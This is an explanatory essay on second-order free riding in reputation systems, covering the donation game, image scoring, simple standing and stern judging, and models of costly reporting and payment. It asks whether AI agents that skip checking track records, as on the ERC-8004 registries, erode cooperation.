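# Second-order free riding in reputation systems, and whether AI agents that skip checking track records erode cooperation

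## Reputation, and who pays to keep it working

A reputation system collects reports of how people, firms or programs have behaved and makes them available to whoever may deal with them next. Online marketplaces rely on such systems, and gossip serves the same purpose in a village. The theory behind them concerns indirect reciprocity, in which third parties help an agent because they know it has helped others. A reputation system works only if someone supplies the information and someone checks it, and both tasks take effort. An agent that cooperates but leaves this effort to others is a second-order free rider, and the second-order free-rider problem is the puzzle of why anyone makes the effort.

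Suppose a purchasing agent, a program that buys services for a company, needs a batch of contracts translated and finds five service agents offering to do the job, none of which it has dealt with before. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for roughly this situation, with public registries on the Ethereum blockchain where agents from different organisations can find one another and read one another's track records. Under a later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a client can rate a service agent from 0 to 100, and any other agent can fetch the ratings or their average. But as the drafters note, one party can manipulate an average over all reviewers by creating many false identities, known as Sybil identities. A careful buyer must therefore also work out which reviewers to believe, which takes computation, time and perhaps a fee to a scoring service. The purchasing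 agent could skip all of this and take the cheapest offer without knowing whether the seller is reliable.

### The donation game

Theorists model such dealings with the donation game. One agent, the donor, can give up an amount *c* so that another, the recipient, gains a larger amount *b*. If the donor refuses, neither gets anything. Let *b* be 5 and *c* be 1. A donor that helps ends with −1 and a donor that refuses ends with 0, so refusing leaves the donor better off in a single encounter, even though helping would have added 4 to the total. If each agent is both donor and recipient, refusing is still better by 1, whatever the other agent does. Two helpers earn 4 each and two refusers earn 0, while a refuser that meets a helper gets 5 and leaves the helper with −1. The donation game is therefore a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, as *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) sets out.

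Suppose the agents now play many times, always with new partners, and the others are discriminators, which help recipients with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. A donor that refuses to help saves 1 but gets a bad reputation, so it misses out on 5 when it is next a recipient.

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) derives how well informed donors must be for this to work. Let *q* be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and suppose donors help recipients whose reputation they don't know. Someone who has refused to help then loses *b* only with probability *q*, and cooperation can be stable only if *q* > *c*/*b*. With the numbers above, more than one donor in five has to know the recipient's reputation. The average number of rounds must also exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*), which is 1.5 if every donor knows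 and 3 if only 40% do. In this model *q* is fixed, and nobody gives up anything to raise it.

### When a refusal is fair

An assessment rule turns an observed action into a good or bad reputation. Three of them recur throughout the literature.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
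| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

Image scoring is Nowak and Sigmund's rule. Simple standing goes back to Robert Sugden's 1986 idea that an agent can refuse to help a bad recipient and keep its good standing. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub named stern judging in *Stern-Judging* (2006), where they simulated 64 tribes of 64 members, gave each tribe its own rule and let the tribes compete. Stern judging did best. It is attractive because every encounter offers exactly one good move and one bad one, and a single good move restores a lost reputation.

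Most of the problems come from the bottom row. Under image scoring, a discriminator that refuses to help a cheat gets a bad reputation itself. It saves 1 by refusing but risks losing 5 when the next donor checks its record, a risk that an agent that helps everyone without checking never takes. The next discriminator then refuses the first one and loses its own good reputation. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, calls the strategy paradoxical for this reason. In the 1998 simulations, the population went through cycles in which discriminators drove out defectors, unconditional helpers drifted in among the discriminators, and defectors returned to exploit the helpers.

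Simple standing and stern judging remove the penalty by treating the refusal as justified. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched the 256 rules that can take account of the donor's action and both parties' reputations, and found only eight that keep cooperation stable. All eight let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without losing its good reputation. However, Sigmund points to a tolerant version of image scoring, by Berger, that can also sustain cooperation. It samples two past actions and forgives a single refusal. Sigmund also observes that eBay's traders are remarkably honest even though its ratings don't depend on the reputation of the customer who gives them.

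### One record or many opinions

A refusal looks justified only to an observer who agrees that the recipient was bad. Many models guarantee this agreement by assuming that someone judges each act and everyone adopts the judgment. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) still takes this shared record as its baseline. Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own record. These records begin to differ as soon as two agents watch different encounters or one misreads what it saw, and *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how such disagreements multiply. Agents that disagree about a recipient will later disagree about whoever deals with that recipient.

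Sigmund calculates the approximate damage, assuming that all agents are discriminators using the same rule, that each keeps a private list, and that an intended act of help fails with a small probability ε. Under simple standing, the share of good opinions settles at 1/(1 + √ε), which is about 91% if one act in a hundred fails. Under stern judging, it settles at one half whatever the error rate, and opinions eventually become no more informative than a coin toss. The rules differ because, as the table shows, when donor and observer disagree about the recipient, a stern observer always condemns the donor, either for helping someone the observer considers bad or for refusing someone the observer considers good. An observer using simple standing condemns only the refusal.

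Image scoring does even worse in this calculation. Good opinions fall to zero because of the chain of refusals, not because agents keep private lists. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) notes that image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so its labels change in the same way whether or not agents share a record.

### Reporting, maintaining and checking

Keeping a shared record useful involves three jobs, and the gains from them go to different agents.

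Reporting means adding an observation to the record. Once the translated contracts arrive, the purchasing agent can rate the translator or get on with its next task. Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2018), in *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, model reporting as a separate payment that the recipient makes after the donor has acted, when it can no longer change what the recipient gets from that interaction. The report helps agents that meet this donor later, and the donor, if it behaved well. The reporter gains nothing unless it meets the same donor again or others treat reporters better. De Rossi and his co-authors mention incentives to provide feedback only as a possible future direction for their standard.

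Someone also has to maintain the record by storing the ratings, combining them into scores and weeding out false identities. Everyone who reads the record benefits, including agents that never contributed a rating, so the Ethereum drafters describe reputation signals as a public good. A marketplace can cover the cost from its fees. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) considers a public alternative. Because stern judging fails when opinions are private, it replaces private opinions with a view broadcast by a body of observers, which the population funds through taxes.

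Checking means consulting a counterparty's record before deciding how to deal with it, and the agent that pays for the check keeps part of the benefit. Suppose a bad translator would cost the buyer 40, one translator in ten is bad, and a check costs 2 and always finds the bad ones. The check saves 4 on average, more than it costs, so a purely selfish buyer would make it. Checking also helps other buyers, because a translator that expects buyers to check has a reason to work honestly for all of them, including those that don't check. A selfish buyer ignores this benefit to others when deciding whether to check.

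The private gain from checking a reputation depends on the setting. Checking can spare a buyer a large loss, but in the donation game a donor that spots a bad recipient saves only *c*. The gain also depends on the assessment rule. Under stern judging, a donor that helps a bad recipient loses its good reputation, so it needs to check the recipient first. Under simple standing, a donor that helps everyone stays good without checking. Under image scoring, checking can even hurt the donor, because it can lead to refusals that count against it.

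Reporting and checking together determine how many donors know a recipient's record, *q* in the 1998 condition. As a rough illustration, suppose recipients report half of all acts and donors independently look up half of their partners. Then *q* is about 0.25, just above the threshold of 0.2 for *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. If either rate drops from 50% to 40%, *q* falls to 0.2 and the condition fails.

### Free riding of the first and second order

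A first-order free rider takes payment or help without giving its share in return, such as a translator that is paid but delivers rubbish. A buyer that pays honestly but never rates anyone or looks anyone up is a second-order free rider.

The distinction comes from research on punishment. In a public goods game, group members pay into a common pool and split the proceeds equally, so those who pay nothing do best. Fines can change that, but *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains that imposing them costs money, so cooperators who do not punish end up better off than those who do. In a group of ten, for example, fining a shirker might cost the punisher 3 and improve behaviour by enough to earn each member 1. Leaving aside the fine itself, the group gains 7 overall, but the punisher loses 2 while every bystander gains 1.

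Price et al. (2002) note that punishment is itself a public good, so each member has an incentive to leave it to others. They credit the argument to Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 work, among others. Oliver (1980) had already compared rewards and punishments in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*. In her analysis, rewards suit efforts that need only a few cooperators. Punishments suit efforts that need everyone, but groups often apply them unevenly, and the resulting hostility can destroy the cooperation they were meant to protect.

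Members of a reputation system punish cheats by refusing to help them. Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, therefore counts unconditional helpers as second-order free riders, because they never refuse a cheat and so allow cheats to spread. Unlike most punishment, refusing saves the punisher the cost of helping, *c*. If the assessment rule excuses justified refusals, the remaining cost is mostly that of information. Santos and colleagues apply the term "second-order free rider" to recipients that keep silent, and cite Suzuki and Kimura's 2013 finding that indirect reciprocity is sensitive to the cost of passing information on. An agent can free ride in one of these ways and not in another, for example by checking every counterparty but never filing a report, or by reporting faithfully but never checking.

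The term "second-order information" uses "second-order" in a different sense, unrelated to who bears a cost. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) defines first-order information as whether the donor cooperated, and second-order information as the recipient's reputation. The three assessment rules differ in whether they use second-order information. An agent that judges by image scoring uses only first-order information but may still pay for every report and every check. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people use second-order information at all. In Tateishi and Imada's experiment, with 604 participants, people rated donors who had refused a good recipient lower than donors who had refused a bad one.

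### How the models decide what survives

To find out whether second-order free riders take over, theorists mostly use evolutionary models. They mix several strategies in one population, compute what each earns against the current mixture, and let the better earners spread. In replicator dynamics, the usual equations for very large populations, a strategy with share *x* grows at the rate *x* times the difference between its own payoff and the average payoff. Models of small populations use imitation. In the one by Santos and colleagues, which has 50 agents, an agent compares itself with another and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the other's lead in payoff. The probability is 50% if they earn the same and about 73% if the other is ahead by 1. Agents also occasionally switch to a random strategy, which brings back strategies that had died out. A strategy is stable if the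 few agents that switch away from it earn less than those that keep it. Biologists read the copying as reproduction, and social scientists read it as learning from success. For software agents, it could represent operators keeping whichever configuration earns most, though that assumes operators behave this way. In the Santos model, an agent's payoff is the help it receives, minus the help it gives and what it spends on reporting. An agent that stops reporting is therefore better off at once, and its strategy spreads unless not reporting also reduces the help that others give it.

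## Models in which any cost of judging others ends cooperation

*Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer* (Suzuki and Kimura, 2013) shows that even a tiny reporting cost ends cooperation if staying silent never affects the help an agent receives. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which some agents free ride on information that others supply. The proof rests on assumptions that a real reputation system may not satisfy.

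### Why silence always earns more

Suzuki and Kimura model an infinite population in which everyone starts with a good reputation. In each round, agents pair up at random and play the donation game, each acting as both donor and recipient. An observer watches what a player does and decides whether to record and report it, at a cost *c_R*. If the observer reports, the player gets a new reputation under an assessment rule that everyone shares. If the observer stays silent, the player keeps its old reputation. At the end of a generation, agents with a higher total payoff tend to leave more offspring.

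A strategy has two parts. The first, *p*, says how likely the agent is to help a good partner and a bad one. The second, *q*, is the probability that it reports what it sees. (This is not the *q* in Nowak and Sigmund's condition, which was the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation.) An agent's average payoff per round is then:

payoff = *b* × (chance that its partner helps it) − *c* × (chance that it helps its partner) − *c_R* × *q*

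Whether the partner helps depends on the agent's reputation. That reputation depends on how the agent treated earlier partners and on whether other agents reported it. The agent's own *q* plays no part, because it never reports on itself and because one agent can't shift the average reporting rate of an infinite population. Whether the agent helps depends on *p* and on the reputations of the others. So *q* appears only in the last term, and the payoff splits in two:

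payoff(*p*, *q*) = game payoff(*p*) − *c_R* × *q*

For any *p*, the best choice is *q* = 0. Suppose *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *c_R* = 0.05, and two agents treat their partners identically, but one reports everything it sees and the other reports nothing. They have the same reputation and give and receive the same help, but the silent one finishes each round 0.05 ahead. Changing the assessment rule makes no difference, because reputations depend on what donors do to recipients and not on what observers do. Suzuki and Kimura prove this for every rule that uses the donor's action and both parties' reputations. It also holds if agents consider their own reputation when deciding whether to help.

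This shows only that reporting disappears. Cooperation then ends because defectors can keep their good reputations. Suppose that nearly everyone is a discriminator, nobody makes mistakes, and a rare defector plays seven rounds. If observers report every act, the defector earns 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards, an average of about 0.7 per round. A discriminator averages 4, before any reporting costs. If observers report half of all acts, the defector averages about 1.4, and if they report one in ten, about 3.7. The defector earns more than a discriminator only when the reporting rate falls below about 7.5%. So in this example most agents can stop reporting before defectors gain an advantage, and someone who tracked only the level of cooperation would see little warning until then.

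### The simulation

The proof covers an infinite population with two possible reputations. Suzuki and Kimura also simulated 200 agents with reputation scores from −5 to 5, all starting at zero. Each round has a randomly chosen donor, recipient and observer. Every agent helps recipients whose score meets its threshold, and either always reports or always stays silent. Agents that intend to help fail 5% of the time, and each trait has a 1% chance per generation of switching to a random value. The benefit of help is 1, and its cost varies between runs from about 0.1 to nearly 1. Agents get an average of three, five or seven turns as a donor per generation.

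When reporting had no cost, cooperation evolved under versions of image scoring, simple standing and stern judging, and it did better when the cost of helping was low and generations were long. With a reporting cost of 0.1, or even 0.01 (1% of the benefit), it failed to evolve under any of the three. These results are averages over 200 runs at the 1,000th generation. Having the recipient file the report instead of a third party didn't improve the outcome.

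A reporting cost of 0.01 is very small here. In the longest generations, an agent that always reports loses about 0.07 to reporting, while full cooperation would earn it around 6 when the cost of helping is low. The way the simulation picks parents may partly explain why such a small cost matters. It uses binary tournaments, which in their standard form draw two agents and let the one with the higher payoff reproduce, however small the difference. Two agents that gave and received the same amount of help would tie if reporting were free, so a cost of 0.01 is enough to decide which one reproduces. The runs also begin with random strategies, so they test whether cooperation can get started, which is harder than sustaining it once everyone cooperates and reports.

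### Observers of the observers

Suzuki and Kimura tried an obvious repair, giving silent observers a bad reputation. They added a second-order observer to each round, which can record whether the first observer reported. The first observer gains a point if it reported and loses one if it stayed silent. Recording this also has a cost for the second-order observer.

Cooperation still failed under all three rules, whatever the cost of helping, unless monitoring cost the second-order observers nothing. Nobody watches these observers, so those that skip monitoring keep their reputations and avoid its cost. They displace the ones that do monitor, and ordinary observers then lose nothing by staying silent.

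A third tier could watch the second, but then someone would have to watch the third. Price et al. describe this infinite regress for punishment, where the group must punish free riders, then those who fail to punish free riders, then those who fail to punish *them*, and so on. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) found the standard solutions unsatisfactory. Some theorists have a state do the punishing, which doesn't explain how people cooperated before there were states. Others assume punishment is costless, but the problem returns if it has any cost. The third solution is to let the chain of punishers go on forever, but Henrich and Boyd doubted that people behave like this and thought it looked like "a mathematical trick".

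Punishing at the higher tiers does become a very small burden in this model. If people make mistakes 1% of the time, a first-tier punisher has to act in about one case in 100. A second-tier punisher has to act only when someone fails to cooperate and someone else then fails to punish it, which is roughly one case in 10,000. The burden shrinks towards zero with each further tier.

In Suzuki and Kimura's model, the costs of reporting stay the same even when everyone behaves well. An observer bears a cost to record good behaviour as well as bad, and a second-order observer bears a cost to confirm that an observer did its job. Recording only misconduct would remove most of the cost, although agents would still need some way to earn back a lost reputation. Even then, the cost would be above zero as long as anyone made mistakes, and in an infinite population agents that didn't report would still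 earn slightly more than those that did.

### Paying and evading discriminators

*Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) begins with a simpler model that leads to the same conclusion. One assessment system monitors every game and maintains a single list of reputations, which all discriminators use. Some discriminators contribute *k* per round to the system, while others evade the contribution. The population also contains unconditional helpers and defectors, who contribute nothing.

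Both kinds of discriminator help the same recipients. The system therefore gives them the same reputations, and other agents help them equally often. Writing P_Z for the payoff of a paying discriminator and P_W for that of an evading one, everything cancels except the contribution:

P_Z − P_W = −*k*

The assessment rule again drops out, as do *b*, *c* and the error rate. For example, suppose that *b* is 5, *c* is 1 and *k* is 0.1, that one in a hundred intended acts of help fails, and that 20% of the population are defectors and the rest are discriminators. The average payoffs per round, under either simple standing or stern judging, are as follows.

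| | Paying discriminators | Evading discriminators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is accurate | 3.01 | 3.11 | 0.68 |
| There is no record and everyone counts as good | none left | 2.97 | 3.96 |

While the record works, defectors do badly and would soon die out. Payers are displaced instead by evading discriminators, who cooperate with everyone who deserves it. In replicator dynamics, the ratio of payers to evaders falls at the rate *k*. It halves about every 7 units of time when *k* is 0.1, and about every 69 when *k* is 0.01. A lower cost therefore slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

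Once the payers are gone, nobody funds the record. The second row of the table shows what happens if agents without a record count as good, as they do in Suzuki and Kimura's model. Discriminators then help everyone, including defectors. Defectors lead by 0.99, the cost of helping adjusted for failed attempts, and keep this lead until they take over. If agents without a record counted as bad instead, discriminators would refuse to help one another and cooperation would stop immediately.

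Sasaki and colleagues argue for this last stage in words, not with their model. Their equations keep the record accurate however few agents contribute to it, so in their model it never becomes too inaccurate to use. In Suzuki and Kimura's equations, the record gradually goes out of date because each missing report leaves an old reputation in place.

Checking a reputation is free in both models. In Suzuki and Kimura's, the cost is for building and spreading a reputation, and every agent sees its partner's reputation without paying. In the model by Sasaki and colleagues, evading discriminators consult the list for free before every decision, like a purchasing agent that looks up every translator but never leaves a rating. An agent that saves money by not looking anyone up is a different case. It would no longer help the same recipients as the agents that do look, so the two payoffs would differ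 by more than the cost of checking.

### What the argument depends on

Any positive cost of judging others ends cooperation, but only under fairly strong assumptions about how agents meet, what they know and how strategies spread.

Most importantly, nobody in either model rewards an agent for contributing, because agents decide whom to help without considering who reports or who pays. Suzuki and Kimura's second-order observers try to reward contributors, but doing so is costly and nobody rewards the observers. Calculations by Santos and colleagues support this point. When every agent reports but never helps anyone, the population gradually stops reporting, because reporting is costly and brings no help in return. When donors can anticipate who will report and help only those agents, reporting can survive. Sasaki and colleagues get a similar result by marking the agents that fail to pay before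 the donation game begins. A public registry that shows who wrote each rating makes contributions visible, but other agents must still choose to treat reporters better.

The models also give everyone the same information, so paying and evading discriminators act alike in the model by Sasaki and colleagues. If only payers could see the list, P_Z − P_W would include the information's value to the agent that holds it, which could exceed *k*. Okada calls it unnatural to assume that everyone knows every recipient's reputation, and models agents that watch some encounters and keep their opinions private. Adding a cost of watching to such a model would create a different incentive, because agents would be paying for information for their own use. Such a model would also bring back the disagreements that a shared record avoids.

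Random encounters matter because they make a reporter unlikely to benefit from its own report. In the simulation with seven turns per generation, an observer that files a report halfway through will be asked to help the same donor an average of about 0.02 times in the rest of the generation, compared with about 0.4 times in a group of ten. If helping costs 0.5 and the report exposes a defector that the observer would otherwise have helped, the expected saving is roughly 0.01 in the large population and 0.2 in the small one. A reporting cost of 0.01 would cancel the first saving but reduce the second by only about 5%. Businesses that buy repeatedly from the same few suppliers are probably closer to the small group.

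Finally, strategies have to spread according to payoff, and differences in payoff have to outweigh chance. Any lead is decisive in the long run in an infinite population, but it may not be in a small one. Suppose 50 agents copy one another by the rule Santos and colleagues use, and silent agents always lead reporters by exactly the cost of reporting, *c_R*. A lone silent agent is then e^(49 × *c_R*) times as likely to convert a population of reporters as a lone reporter is to convert a silent population. If *c_R* is 0.1, this ratio is about 134 to 1, and silence almost always wins. If *c_R* is 0.01, the ratio is only 1.6 to 1, and reporting would return by chance quite often. The claim that *any* cost is fatal therefore applies only to large populations, or to selection that responds to tiny differences in payoff.

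Agents may also copy the majority, and Henrich and Boyd show that a slight tendency to do so can sustain punishment. Suppose that a punisher loses a third as much payoff as the agent it punishes, and that one act in a hundred goes wrong. Once cooperation and punishment are common, conformity needs a weight of only about 0.3% against payoff, because there is so little left to punish. If punishment persists at one tier, it makes punishing worthwhile at the tier below, and so on down to cooperation.

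It is less clear that conformity could sustain reporting. Henrich and Boyd measure each payoff difference against the largest value it can take. If agents report every encounter, the payoff difference between reporting and not reporting is always at its largest, so by their formula conformity would need a weight of more than 50%. They consider that extremely unlikely, since useful new practices could then never spread. If agents reported only bad experiences, and one encounter in twenty was bad, the formula would require a weight of about 5%. Among agents that mostly follow the majority, a convention of reporting only bad experiences might therefore survive, even though one of reporting everything would not.

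### Possible escape routes

Suzuki and Kimura suggest several ways in which reporting might survive in nature, without adding them to their own model.

Competition between groups might sustain cooperation. If reporters happen to gather in the same groups, those groups cooperate and outperform the rest. With *b* at 5, *c* at 1 and a reporting cost of 0.1, each member of a group of reporters earns 3.9, while members of a group of defectors earn nothing. But a silent member of the successful group earns 4, so silence keeps spreading inside it. The outcome depends on how quickly groups replace one another compared with how quickly silence spreads within them. Henrich and Boyd doubt that genetic evolution can work this way in humans, because people move between groups too often for groups to stay genetically different. They think culture can do better, since conformity can maintain cooperation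 in one group while it spreads to others.

Networks could have a similar effect. If agents deal only with their neighbours and copy the most successful one, reporters can form clusters in which indirect reciprocity works. Sasaki and colleagues point to models of punishment in which local interaction separates punishers from second-order free riders, but they note that little is known about how information costs affect reputation on a network. A market in which any buyer can hire any seller offers little of this protection, unless agents deal mostly with a limited group of partners.

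Reporting might also benefit agents in another game they play, which could make up for a cost that looks prohibitive in the donation game alone. In small populations, agents may not need reports, because they can watch one another directly. People, and even rats, are more likely to help a stranger after receiving help themselves. This "upstream" reciprocity seems to depend on something like gratitude rather than reputation and needs no record of anyone's past, but Suzuki and Kimura found few theoretical explanations of how it could have evolved.

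## Models in which the cost of reputation does get paid

In Suzuki and Kimura's model, agents that stay silent outcompete those that report, because other agents treat reporters no better. Three later models avoid this outcome. Sasaki and colleagues have agents pay for the reputation system before they play, and mark those that don't. Santos and colleagues let donors foresee which recipients will report on them. Nakamura and Dieckmann leave the work to services that charge for their information and compete for clients.

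### Paying before play

In Sasaki and colleagues' model, agents begin each round by deciding whether to pay *k* into a central account, and then play the donation game. The assessment system labels every agent good or bad, as usual, and also labels it "nice" if it has paid or "nasty" if it hasn't. The four strategies are the same as in the basic model, except that discriminators, including the evading ones, now help only recipients that are both good and nice. The assessment rules treat a nasty recipient like a bad one, so a donor can refuse to help it and stay good.

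To see when paying is stable, suppose that nearly everyone is a paying discriminator and that the system never mislabels a payment. Let *e* be the probability that an intended act of help fails, and *g* the share of payers with a good reputation. A payer that meets a good recipient tries to help, and comes away good with probability 1 − *e*. A payer that meets a bad recipient refuses, and always comes away good. The share of good payers therefore settles where

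*g* = (1 − *e*) × *g* + (1 − *g*)

which gives *g* = 1/(1 + *e*). An average payer receives help in a fraction (1 − *e*)*g* of rounds and gives it equally often, so it earns (1 − *e*)*g*(*b* − *c*) − *k*. A rare defector saves both costs, but nobody helps it because it hasn't paid, so it earns nothing. Payers do better than defectors if

(1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*) × (*b* − *c*) > *k*

The net gain from cooperation, reduced slightly by failed attempts, has to exceed the fee. When it does, evading discriminators and unconditional helpers are no threat, because they help payers, get nothing back and earn less than defectors. The condition is the same under simple standing and stern judging, because the two rules differ only in how they rate donors that help a bad or nasty recipient, which payers never do.

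Sasaki and colleagues illustrate this with *b* = 1.5, *c* = 1, *e* = 0.01 and *k* = 0.3. The left side is then 0.49, which exceeds the fee of 0.30 even though the fee takes more than half of the net gain from cooperation. With *b* = 5, the condition holds for any fee below 3.92.

Stability only means that a few deviants can't spread. Whether a population reaches the paying state depends on its starting mix of strategies. In the example, under simple standing, about 61.5% of starting mixes lead there. The rest lead to populations of defectors and evading discriminators, where nobody pays or helps.

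According to the equations, if all non-payers are defectors, payers must make up about 61% of the population before they earn more than the defectors. (The similarity to 61.5% is a coincidence.) Evading discriminators make it much easier for payers to come out ahead, because they help payers and refuse one another. In a population of defectors and evading discriminators, a lone payer earns more than anyone else once evading discriminators exceed about 20%.

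This model probably overstates how easily funding can get started because in it, as in the basic model, the record stays accurate however few agents fund it. A lone payer can therefore rely on a system that its fee of 0.3 could hardly keep running.

### Seeing who has paid

A payment system can mistakenly mark a payer as nasty or an evader as nice. Sasaki and colleagues work out the conditions with such errors in a supplement. In their example, if the system mislabels one agent in ten, the advantage of paying over defecting, before the fee, falls from 0.49 to 0.43. This advantage drops below the fee of 0.30 when the error rate reaches about 23%.

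The system doesn't need to check every agent in every round either. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* replaces the fee with a tax and the complete payment record with random audits. The institution audits each agent with probability δ per round and assigns a bad reputation to any evader it finds. Discriminators then refuse to cooperate with the evader, which doesn't reduce their own payoff. Agents would rationally pay a tax of up to the entire net gain from cooperation, because stern judging without a shared record yields no cooperation. If the actual tax is a fraction *r* of this maximum, discriminators who evade it cannot spread as long as δ > *r*.

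With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and a 1% rate of mistaken judgments, the maximum is 3.96. A tax of 0.1 is about 2.5% of that, so auditing one agent in 40 each round is enough. An evader would save 0.1 and run a 2.5% risk of losing help worth about 5.

The same model also allows agents to bribe the institution instead of paying it, a problem Sasaki and colleagues leave out. In each round, a member that takes bribes has a probability β of being exposed by an audit of the institution and losing its salary, so it wants a bribe of at least β times that salary. Since taxes fund the salary, lower taxes reduce the minimum bribe it will accept.

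In a population of 1,000 agents with the same *b* and *c*, a defector that bribes its way to a permanent good reputation does worse than honest taxpayers if β is above roughly 0.4%, given a tax of 10% of the maximum. With a tax of 2.5%, β must be above about 1.2%. A lower tax therefore means that the system can deter evasion with fewer audits of its users but needs more audits of its own staff. The staff audits have no cost in the model, and nobody in the population carries them out. The question of who watches the observers therefore returns, though it now applies to a few officials rather than to everyone who might report.

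### Payers that still help non-payers

Pre-assessment relies on payers refusing to help non-payers. Sasaki and colleagues leave open what happens if some payers are "nonlinking discriminators", which help anyone with a good reputation, whether or not the recipient has paid.

While everyone pays, nonlinking discriminators never meet a non-payer, so they earn the same as strict payers and their share can drift upwards by chance. This drift is harmless at first, because a discriminator that evades the fee saves *k* but loses the help of every strict payer. In the example, it saves 0.3 and loses about 1.47 times the share of agents that are strict, so evading is profitable only when fewer than about 20% of agents are strict. With a fee of 0.03, that threshold would be about 2%.

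The drift may also correct itself. Once evaders appear, a strict payer saves *c* each time it refuses to help one, while a nonlinking discriminator helps and bears the cost. Strict payers should then begin to become more common again. But this takes time, and it works only if the remaining payers can maintain the record until then.

A few errors in the payment record give strict payers an advantage over nonlinking ones. Suppose the system wrongly marks 1% of payers as nasty. A strict payer refuses to help these agents, while a nonlinking payer helps them and loses about 0.01 per round under simple standing. Under stern judging, the nonlinking payer also gets a bad reputation for helping a nasty recipient, which raises its total loss to about 0.025. These figures are rough, but Sasaki and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that errors in the first stage can put strict payers ahead.

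*Linkage Based on the Kandori Norm Successfully Sustains Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Inaba and Takahashi, 2019) simulates a closely related problem. Agents first choose whether to contribute to a public good, then play a giving game in which "linkage" strategies refuse to help those that didn't contribute. In earlier simulations, linkage survived when agents in both stages sometimes failed to do what they intended, but not when they misperceived what others did. Inaba and Takahashi tried four assessment rules and found that linkage could survive misperception too. It was most robust under the Kandori norm (also called stern judging), because an agent that helps a non-contributor gets a bad reputation itself.

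Stern judging may therefore be the safer choice for pre-assessment, even though the stability condition doesn't distinguish it from simple standing. However, the simulations started with every agent already using linkage. Inaba and Takahashi note that linkage cannot invade a population that doesn't practise it, so they haven't explained how agents would start refusing non-payers.

### Helping only those that will report

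Unlike a fee, which players pay before the game, a report comes after the recipient has been helped. Recipients in the model by Santos and colleagues still report, because donors can tell in advance which recipients will do so.

A donor in this model sees a recipient as one of four types, depending on whether its reputation is good or bad and whether it seems likely to report. A strategy specifies whether to help each type and whether to report when the agent is the recipient. These five yes-or-no choices give 2⁵ = 32 strategies. Santos and colleagues let them compete in a population of 50 agents with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, under each of 16 assessment rules. Reporting costs *c_R*, and donors misjudge a recipient's intention to report with probability τ, the anticipation error.

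The donor has a selfish reason to care about this intention. If the recipient reports, helping can earn the donor a good reputation. If the recipient stays silent, nobody else learns what the donor did, and in the model they guess with even odds. Helping a silent recipient therefore lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and does nothing for the donor's reputation. Refusing avoids that loss and also punishes silence. Unlike monitoring by Suzuki and Kimura's second-order observers, this punishment doesn't reduce the payoff of whoever carries it out.

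Only two rules, stern judging and simple standing, sustain much cooperation, and stern judging does better at every reporting cost and anticipation error tested. Cooperation stays below 20% under image scoring and shunning. Both rules penalise a donor for refusing a bad recipient, and under shunning a donor earns a good reputation only by helping a good one. Under stern judging, some cooperation survives even when donors misjudge about one recipient in ten and a report costs 0.2, which is 20% of the cost of helping and 4% of the benefit. In Suzuki and Kimura's simulation, a cost of 1% of the benefit was enough to prevent cooperation.

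The small population helps reporting get started. In a group of silent defectors, a lone agent that switches to reporting and to helping only good agents that report loses 0.2 per round (*c_R* = 0.2) and gains nothing. Switchers gain more than they lose once there are about six of them, assuming that half of them have a good reputation at any time. Six of 50 agents can easily switch by chance. In a very large population, about 10% of all agents would have to switch, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

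Under stern judging, the population then spends most of its time in one of two states. Everyone reports in both states. In one, agents help good recipients that report, and everyone has a good reputation. In the other, they help *bad* recipients that report, and everyone has a bad reputation. Swapping the two labels leaves stern judging unchanged, so "bad" can come to mark the agents that others trust. An outside observer would have to look at who gets help to know what the scores mean.

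### Why accurate anticipation matters

Cooperation in this model depends heavily on the anticipation error being small. Once everyone reports, selection favours only one change, towards donors that help all good recipients, whether or not they seem likely to report. Such donors avoid refusing a reporter by mistake. Refusing a good recipient saves 1, but if the recipient does report, the donor gets a bad reputation and may miss out on 5. Helping all good recipients raises a donor's payoff by roughly 0.04 per round when τ is 1% and by about 0.3 when it is 10%.

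If such donors take over, silent recipients get as much help as reporters, so they again save *c_R* without any penalty. This resembles the drift towards payers that help non-payers, except that selection actively favours the change here. Santos and colleagues found that the change is rare at a 1% error rate, which is why reporting lasts as long as it does.

The two models differ in who makes the mistake. In one, the payment system mislabels an agent. Everyone sees the same wrong label, and a donor that acts on it keeps its good reputation. In the other, a donor misjudges whether a recipient intends to report, and if it refuses to help as a result, others hold the refusal against it. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and a fee of 0.1, Sasaki and colleagues' formulas give a stable paying state even if the system mislabels almost half of all agents, although agents would cooperate far less.

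Bluffing, where an agent signals that it will report and then doesn't, is a more serious problem than honest mistakes. The recipient decides whether to report after receiving help, so a bluffer would get the same help as a reporter and avoid the cost of reporting. *Indirect Reciprocity and Costly Assessment in Multiagent Systems* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos) explicitly assumes a direct link between what a recipient intends and what the donor can anticipate, and leaves bluffing, along with false and malicious reports, to later work.

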